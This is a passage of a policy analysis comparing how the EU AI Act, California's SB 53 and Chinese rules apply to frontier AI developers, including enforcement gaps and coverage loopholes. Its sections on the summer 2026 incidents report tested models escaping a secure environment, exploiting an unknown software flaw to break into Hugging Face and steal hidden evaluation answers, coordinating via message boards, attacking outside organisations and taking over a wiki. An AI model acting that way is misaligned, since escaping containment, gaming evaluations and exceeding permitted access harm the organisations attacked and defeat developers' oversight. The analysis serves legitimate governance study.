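The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, the firm that DeepSeek hired under privacy law, and Prighter also represents unnamed general-purpose AI providers. Mätzler writes that the office now expects developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative, and that it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

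Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright. The Commission separately asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security, including how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

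These were the mildest kind of formal request. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second demand, then fine the company for ignoring it. It can later evaluate the model and order changes. In September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

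As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model under these rules. Its visible follow-up has focused on US companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' own figures, including those for training compute.

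Staffing may be one reason for the slow pace. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate from September of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said the Commission's enforcement falls short.

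A small staff is a bigger problem with distant developers, because dealing with them takes more work. OpenAI and Anthropic are in close contact with the Commission and have strong commercial reasons to reply to it. If a developer doesn't reply, officials would have to find the right company, establish when it put its model on the market, send repeated demands and perhaps test the model themselves.

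### Have Chinese developers answered?

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients of the August requests, so it isn't publicly known whether they included any Chinese developer. Euractiv contacted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, but none responded immediately. It doesn't mention contacting a Chinese company.

Some of the recipients were probably Chinese. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found only 12 developers with models above 10^25 operations, so a list of more than 30 companies must go well beyond the largest laboratories. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai offer well-known models in Europe, and any of them that hadn't published a training summary would have been an obvious one to ask. But this is an inference, and it doesn't show whether they answered.

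The public also doesn't know which Chinese developers have appointed a representative under the AI Act. DeepSeek appointed Prighter for privacy law, and would need to give the firm a separate mandate for the AI Act. Article 54 requires a representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Critics could ask each developer to name its representative, and a developer that has appointed one would have little reason to refuse.

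The only public list that hints at how Chinese developers would respond to a binding demand concerns a different duty, labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the EU's voluntary code on such labelling by early August 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that no Chinese model developer was among them and that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company singled out by name. This is weak evidence because not signing a voluntary code breaks no law.

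The Commission's leverage may grow as these companies sell more in Europe. Huxiu reports that the German engineering company Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its product-management software. Alibaba would risk losing customers like Siemens if the Commission restricted its models. But many European companies choose Chinese models because they can be downloaded and run on a company's own hardware, and a developer that earns nothing from those users has much less to lose from a restriction.

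## Can a developer avoid the rules by not selling or not releasing a model?

A developer can avoid most EU duties by keeping its model off the European market, and probably nearly all of them by never releasing it anywhere. Neither choice exempts it from California's SB 53, which applies as soon as a large enough training run begins. But a company that releases nothing has few duties in California unless its revenue is above $500 million.

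Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Bloomberg has reported that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

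### What starts each duty

California defines a frontier developer by what it trains, while the EU defines a provider by what it puts on the market. The same step can therefore have very different consequences under the two laws:

| What the developer does | California (SB 53) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a training run above the threshold | Incident reports, whistleblower protection and a ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk; large developers also need a framework | Notice to the Commission, though it isn't clear that this applies if the developer plans no EU release |
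| Uses the model internally | Large developers send the state summaries of any risk assessments | Usually nothing |
| Gives outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model | Nothing more | Usually nothing |
| Releases the model, but not in the EU | Transparency report | Usually nothing |
| Releases the model in the EU | Transparency report, if it hasn't already published one | All the duties for that kind of model |

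New York and Illinois mostly follow California, although New York also requires some connection between the model and the state.

Not selling a model in California does little to help a developer avoid the rules. The definition of deployment in AGORA's text of the law doesn't mention where the model's users are, so a San Francisco laboratory that sold its model only in Japan would still owe a transparency report.

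The exception for evaluation is easier to exploit. Access doesn't count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could try to describe a long commercial preview as a test. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified for this exception. Selected organisations were given the model to find security flaws in their own software, so they were using it rather than evaluating it.

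### Staying out of the European market

Meta is the best-known developer to have excluded Europeans from a model it was giving away. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence gave no rights to the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use the small text-only versions. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction, and because all its models were multimodal, Europeans got no rights to any of them.

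Meta's main dispute in Europe at the time was about privacy. Ireland's regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Other companies also held products back, for various reasons:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | Talks with privacy regulators |
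| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in April 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, which Apple said could force it to weaken security |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months after the US | Little explanation |

These delays are weak evidence that developers will leave Europe to escape the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. But they do show that large companies are willing to go without European users for months, and that most eventually launch there.

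European officials wanted to examine Mythos, a model that Anthropic wasn't offering to the general public anywhere. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once it had its enforcement powers. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web.

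The Commission probably could not have forced Anthropic to share Mythos if no European customer had it, because the Commission's powers apply to providers. Supplying the model commercially to one European bank would probably have made Anthropic a provider.

Meta has since become more cautious about publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026, was closed. Meta can keep a closed model out of Europe by refusing European accounts, without relying on a licence. But if it offers Europeans its own assistant built on such a model, the Commission will treat the model as on the market. It isn't clear whether Meta would exclude Europeans from a future open model.

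### When somebody else brings the model in

Even if a developer doesn't offer its model in the EU, another company can build the model into a product and sell that product there. The European Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, so its guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market when the product is. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the exclusion covers products intended for the EU. If it has, the company that built the product becomes the provider.

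Meta's terms may not meet that standard. They exclude European individuals and companies but make an exception for end users of products that contain the model. Suppose a company in Boston builds Llama 4 into a customer-service tool and sells the tool to German shops. Meta's terms seem to allow this, so the Commission could argue that Meta never fully excluded the EU and is still the provider. Meta would reply that it granted no rights to anyone established there. A licence that banned any use of the model in products for the EU market would settle the matter in the developer's favour.

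If Meta's exclusion did count, the Boston company would take on the provider's duties, though probably only the lighter ones. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The open-source exemption wouldn't apply, because Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

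Even the lighter duties would be difficult for the Boston company:

- **Technical documentation:** It could copy the architecture and token count from Meta's model card and run its own tests, but it couldn't describe how Meta selected and cleaned the data.
- **Training-content summary:** It would have to summarise data it has never seen.
- **Copyright policy:** It could adopt a policy for its own future work, but it couldn't go back and respect the objections of publishers whose work Meta had already used.

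The Commission's guidelines limit the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification itself, but they set no similar limit for a company that takes over an excluded model unchanged. The Boston company would need Meta's help to comply, and Meta would have little reason to give it. Complying would be even harder with a systemic-risk model, because the company would also have to assess risks from a training run that somebody else had finished.

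In practice, a careful company would choose a different model, so the rule is more useful for keeping excluded models out of European products than for producing documents about them.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Three parts of the AI Act protect a developer that releases nothing. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The definition of a provider applies only when somebody places the model on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Zhang Ying, a Chinese legal commentator writing on Huxiu, argues that the Act's drafters had a finished, static model in mind and so failed to cover dangerous models still in development.

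The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. One of its examples is using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company never sold its best model but used it to decide which people in the EU could open an account, that use would probably count.

The rules are harder to apply to research. Suppose a laboratory uses an unreleased model to write training code for the chatbot it sells in France. The laboratory could argue that the model wasn't essential because its engineers could have written the code themselves. That argument gets weaker as staff hand more of the work to the model, but neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how much of the work it must do to count as essential.

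The Commission's guidelines also treat a large pre-training run and everything the developer later builds from it as one model, whose lifecycle starts with that run. If a laboratory already sells one version in Europe, a more capable version from the same run therefore counts as part of the model already on the market. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which would include the testing of the newer version.

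### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. The Next Web reported that two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, escaped from a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to their evaluation.

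OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Zhang says Muse Spark also got into external systems during evaluations.

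The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one subject was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In November the Commission asked for more information. Uuk lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

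### Does the AI Act cover an escape?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the dispute. He also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

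An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during the testing phase but can intervene if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and has European customers. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell has the better reading of the text. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face. The virus comparison is a good reason for legislators to give the Commission power over escapes, but it doesn't show that they did. The research exclusion in Article 2 doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe a planned trial, and OpenAI's test became a real-world one by accident.

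The Commission has a stronger argument if it focuses on the model instead of the escape. If OpenAI was already selling Sol or another model from the same pre-training run in Europe, then under the Commission's guidelines, it had to manage that model's risks during internal tests too. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would fit this argument. The argument wouldn't apply to an unreleased model from a new training run. The guidelines also aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could reject the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle.

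A separate incident suggests that developers sometimes report incidents before it's clear that the law requires them to. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the takeover doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

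But the report may not have been prompt. The agents had been active on the wiki since the spring, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived.

### What California required

SB 53 clearly applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers internal use and both companies are far above the revenue threshold. But the state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the law's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

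The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused in one case by tampering with or stealing a model's weights and in the other by a loss of control. A third requires catastrophic harm, such as over $1 billion in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk describes an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control, but the break-in did too little damage to qualify.

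The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the break-in might meet some of that category's conditions but doubted that it met them all.

The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI, which was testing whether its models could hack. The law also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and a model that can find an unknown flaw and use it to break into a company is fair evidence of that. The case that the law applied is weakest on deception. Escaping from a test environment defeats a developer's controls, but the models could have done that without misleading anyone.

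OpenAI and Anthropic had other duties under SB 53 that didn't depend on the damage. Their frameworks had to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Either company violated the law if it didn't follow its own framework during the tests. But SB 53 doesn't specify whether testing a model counts as using it internally.

The attorney general eventually sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, on 16 November (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, some involving access to personal information (Mills 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state used general laws against the best-known AI safety failure of the year, which suggests that it didn't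 think SB 53 gave it a strong enough case. OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force during the summer. It isn't clear that their incident reporting rules would have helped, since they share most of California's wording. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, might help. An outside auditor will check whether a large developer follows its framework, and could find failures in internal testing that the developer had no duty to report.

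### A laboratory that sells nothing

Suppose a San Francisco laboratory has $4 billion from investors and no revenue, and plans to sell nothing until it has a far stronger system. Safe Superintelligence announced a similar plan in 2024. In 2027 the laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. In 2029 it trains a much more capable model and sells it worldwide.

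- **California:** The laboratory has the light duties from the day the 2027 run begins, so it needs no framework and sends the state no summaries about internal use. In 2029 it publishes the basic transparency report. If it earns $2 billion that year, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2030.
- **Illinois:** The pattern is the same, and the first audit comes only after the laboratory becomes large.
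- **New York:** It has no duties before 2029 if all the work happens elsewhere. A researcher who runs the model from a flat in Brooklyn might change that. After the launch it has the light duties.
- **EU:** It probably has no duties for the 2027 model, which never reaches the market. For the 2029 model it has the full set as soon as it launches in Europe, whatever its revenue. It would also need records from the development period, because the Commission expects risk assessment to begin with pre-training.

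If a company with large sales controlled the laboratory, the parent's revenue would count in California. The laboratory would then need to have a published framework in 2027 and send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state. The EU would still require almost nothing until the launch.

Suppose the 2027 model escapes during a test in 2028 and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's models did. If California still interpreted its law as it did in 2026, the laboratory wouldn't have to report the break-in. The Commission would also have a weaker case than it has against OpenAI, because the laboratory would have no model on the European market.

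## What rules bind Chinese developers at home?

China regulates DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance, in some ways more strictly than the United States regulates its own developers. Each company must go through a government security process before it opens a chatbot to the mainland public, and must control what the chatbot produces. But the rules mostly concern illegal content, discrimination and users' rights. No binding rule appears to require a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. The main rules also don't cover models that a developer uses only internally, and probably don't cover models that it releases only as weights.

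China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, describes three layers of rules instead: framework legislation, administrative measures and technical standards.

### Opening a chatbot to the public

Seven Chinese agencies issued the most important administrative measures in July 2023 (translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the mainland public, including through an API. They have no revenue or compute threshold, so a start-up has the same duties as ByteDance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably too small to fall under California's SB 53, but Moonshot can't offer it to the Chinese public without following these rules.

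A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators have read that phrase broadly enough to include general chatbots. This official filing works much like a licence, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, can delay a launch until it is satisfied.

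Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads the rules on synthetic content as requiring algorithm filings from both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies its model. On that reading, if a travel company built a public chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, both companies would have to file.

Once the service is open, the provider has to:

- keep out prohibited content, which ranges from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to obscenity and false information
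- stop any illegal output it discovers, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report it
- act against users it finds breaking the law, keep the records, and report them
- label generated content.

Separate labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden labels in file metadata.

### What the safety tests cover

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to test a service. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, the standard lists 31 risks:

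- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including the promotion of terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive services, such as medical ones.

The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

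The list doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A tester could put a question about nerve agents under terrorism, but the standard doesn't require one. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for such questions, because a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent could be enough for a terrorist, whereas a chatbot that gives one offensive answer in ten does limited harm. Because the tests measure what a model writes, they would probably miss an agent's ability to break into computer systems.

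The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. Developers still have good reason to follow it, because it supports the filing process. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it. But CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. The standard calls only for another in-house assessment after a major model update.

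### Internal models and weights released abroad

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. ByteDance could therefore train a much stronger model than the one behind its Doubao chatbot and use it for its own research without filing it under these measures. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules on human-like companion chatbots that would also cover only services offered to the mainland public, in a draft reprinted by Huanqiu (2025).

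Ethics rules may cover some internal research. Since December 2023, China has required organisations to put certain sensitive technology projects through an ethics review, including some work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. More recent draft measures, translated by CSET, would require anyone doing AI research to consider ethics throughout the process and keep AI controllable, but it isn't clear whether that wording is now in force. An internal ethics committee could ask about catastrophic risk, but a general principle of controllability doesn't specify which tests to run.

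The 2023 measures don't mention publishing weights. Uploading weights for foreigners to download isn't a service to the mainland public, and it probably isn't a content-generation service at all. A Chinese company that used the weights to build a public chatbot would be a provider under the measures, but a company in Brazil that built one for Brazilians wouldn't.

All five developers run public services in China, so a model they publish abroad has often been through the Chinese process in some form. That gives foreign users limited reassurance, because some of the controls in the standard, such as keyword filters on users' questions and staff who monitor the service, are part of the developer's service and don't come with the model's weights.

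### The Cybersecurity Law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI, but it gives developers no specific duties. Under the article, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state will support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision.

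The law's older, general duties matter more, because an AI company that runs a website or API is also a network operator. It must fix security flaws in its products, report them to the authorities, and report cybersecurity incidents. The law also bans supplying tools "specifically used" for hacking. That ban probably doesn't cover a general-purpose open-weight model, even one good at hacking, because people use it for many other things.

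Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a serious incident to the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Reportable incidents include those that expose the personal information of more than a million people or cause direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Within 30 days of resolving an incident, the operator must send the authorities a review of its causes and the lessons learned.

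Suppose a model that Z.ai was testing broke into another Chinese company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The victim would have to report the break-in if the damage was large enough. Z.ai's duty is less clear, because the rules were written for operators whose systems fail or come under attack. But the rules also cover threats to national security, social order or the public interest, categories broad enough for officials to demand a report. If the model had only deceived Z.ai's staff during a test and done no damage, the Chinese rules would probably not require a report, though California's law might.

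Fines under the Cybersecurity Law are modest. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) puts the new maximum fine for failing to protect a network at 2 million yuan (about $286,000) for ordinary operators and 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure. The amendment also extended the law to any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, but not to harm that Chinese models cause people in other countries.

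### Guidance and voluntary pledges

Chinese documents do discuss catastrophic risk, but the ones that do so most directly aren't binding:

- **The AI Safety Governance Framework** comes from the standards committee that also administers GB/T 45654. The committee published it in September 2024, and a second version a year later that covers loss of control and misuse involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards but has no penalties.
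- **The AI Safety Commitments** are an industry pledge from December 2024. Seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai). They promised measures such as safety teams and testing before release, but not to publish individual frameworks with danger thresholds.
- **The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework** is a July 2025 proposal by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It is the closest of the three to a Western laboratory's safety framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers shouldn't cross, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

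Chinese companies could adopt the last framework now, and it covers many of the topics that SB 53 requires developers to address. But neither Concordia AI nor the laboratory can make Moonshot or DeepSeek use it.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed a voluntary international pledge to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. It appears to have missed that deadline.

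Chinese regulators also issue guidelines. In May 2026, three agencies published guidelines emphasising the safety and controllability of AI agents, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the agencies will probably pay attention to these guidelines, but outsiders can't treat them as enforceable duties.

### How the Chinese rules compare with SB 53

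| Subject | California's SB 53 | Binding Chinese rules | Chinese guidance and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large developers must write, publish and follow one | None; services must disclose basics such as suitable uses | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory offer a model framework |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | Large developers must publish summaries when they release a model | Security assessment before launch, mostly about content; results go to regulators | The governance framework and the Concordia AI proposal both cover weapons and loss of control |
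| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Usually within four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents; illegal content and illegal use also reportable | Nothing enforceable |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks, who can sue | Anyone may report threats to cybersecurity; officials must keep the person's identity secret | Nothing enforceable |

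China is stricter on incident reporting because its deadlines are shorter and developers must report illegal use even if nobody is hurt. If Alibaba discovers a customer using Qwen to plan a bank hack, it must restrict the customer's use of the model and tell the authorities. Under SB 53, an American developer that stopped the same customer before the hack probably wouldn't have to report it to California.

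California's law protects employees who blow the whistle more strongly than the Chinese law does. The Chinese law protects the "lawful rights and interests" of people who report threats to cybersecurity, but it doesn't expressly stop an employer from firing them or require an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. It also isn't clear that an employee's report about a model's biological capabilities would count as reporting a threat to cybersecurity.

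The biggest difference is that Chinese rules don't require even the largest developers to publish a framework or a summary of their risk assessments. They only require providers to tell users about a service's limitations and give summary information about its model, which is closer to what California requires of a small frontier developer.

### Plans for a national AI law

At a briefing on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. The agency also plans safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang said officials would push developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also make compliance easier through transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes",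 in which companies can test products under supervision with more room for mistakes. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) has the fullest account of the briefing.

Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the current rules. If they applied from the start of training, as "life-cycle" suggests, they could cover models that developers never offer to the public. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies that the plans would cover. But Wang's remarks don't show whether developers would have to disclose risks, or whether they would disclose them to the public or only to officials.

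The government doesn't appear to have published a draft. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed the day after the briefing that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Academics have written several unofficial proposals, including AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, collected in 2024, and one from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

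Critics have reason to expect a comprehensive AI law eventually, but not to count on one soon. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for 2026. The planning agency had already promised in July to speed it up. But the State Council also listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

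### Strong powers, little disclosure

There is strong evidence for the view that Chinese regulators have more control over their companies than Western regulators have over theirs. Chinese officials can delay a chatbot before launch, whereas California's attorney general can only act after a developer breaks a rule. During an inspection, Chinese regulators can make a provider explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. Network operators must also assist the police and security agencies. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service, which would cost Alibaba far more than a 2-million-yuan fine.

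Chinese authorities have also punished large companies severely. In 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's apps, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion for data and cybersecurity violations. Legal 500 reports that the authorities have recently shifted from writing AI rules to active supervision.

The public learns very little from this supervision. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing process, but not their test results, so outsiders cannot tell which dangerous abilities, if any, a developer tested for. The 2023 measures require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential, and the Cybersecurity Law lets them use what they learn only to protect cybersecurity.

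California also keeps incident reports confidential, but it requires large developers to publish their own documents. Outsiders can compare those documents with a company's behaviour, and employees can point out false statements in them.

Chinese regulators may be privately asking Moonshot and DeepSeek hard questions about weapons and loss of control. They have the power to ask, and the second version of the governance framework shows that Chinese experts take those risks seriously. But regulators also have a reason not to press too hard, because the government wants Chinese models to succeed abroad. TMTPost (2026) reported that when the planning agency promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, its spokesman also celebrated more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models.

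## How could the laws cover more developers, and at what cost?

Legislators could cover well-funded laboratories with few sales by counting research spending instead of revenue. To cover efficient models such as Kimi K3, they would have to lower the compute threshold or let a regulator designate models based on their capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would cover most of the well-funded laboratories with few sales but not K3, and it might stop California from lowering its compute threshold.

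### How each test would treat two developers

In a hypothetical example, one developer is a San Francisco laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year, spent $1.5 billion on AI research and earned $80 million from its first sales. The other is a Chinese developer that trained an open-weight model nearly matching the best US models, using 3 × 10^25 operations. It spent $600 million on research and earned $300 million, partly from American customers.

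| Test | San Francisco laboratory | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | Light duties | No duties |
| More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Full duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and annual audit | No duties |
| Current state laws with the compute threshold cut to 10^25 | Light duties | Light duties |
| Capability trigger | Full duties if its model is capable enough | Full duties if its model is capable enough |

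Lowering the revenue threshold to $100 million, the figure in an earlier draft of SB 53, would still leave the San Francisco lab with only the lighter duties.

### Counting research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

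Because the test includes planned spending, a fast-growing laboratory couldn't spend a year at the frontier with only light duties just because its accounts weren't ready yet. The test would probably also cover Alibaba and ByteDance, regardless of how much compute their models used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duties to be tied to the company too. The company might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. These reports would cover models released before the company became large, which the state laws can miss, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new.

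Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from a single large model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, which rarely happens to a drug after it leaves the factory.

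One objection is that a company could evade coverage by splitting its research budget among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already disregard such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious because only five to ten US firms are at the frontier. The affiliate rules in the state laws work similarly.

They find it harder to answer the objection that the test covers too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a test based on very high spending will miss those companies. The invented Chinese developer is one example. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate developers the test misses.

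The spending test could also exempt some developers that California covers today. A laboratory could complete a training run of 10^26 operations and still spend far less than $1 billion. If spending replaced compute as the test, that laboratory would no longer have even the light duties. A law could avoid this by covering any developer that meets either test, which is one of several combinations the paper mentions.

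Spending would also be harder for outsiders to check than compute, because private companies usually keep their research budgets secret. A regulator would need the power to inspect their accounts.

### Capability triggers

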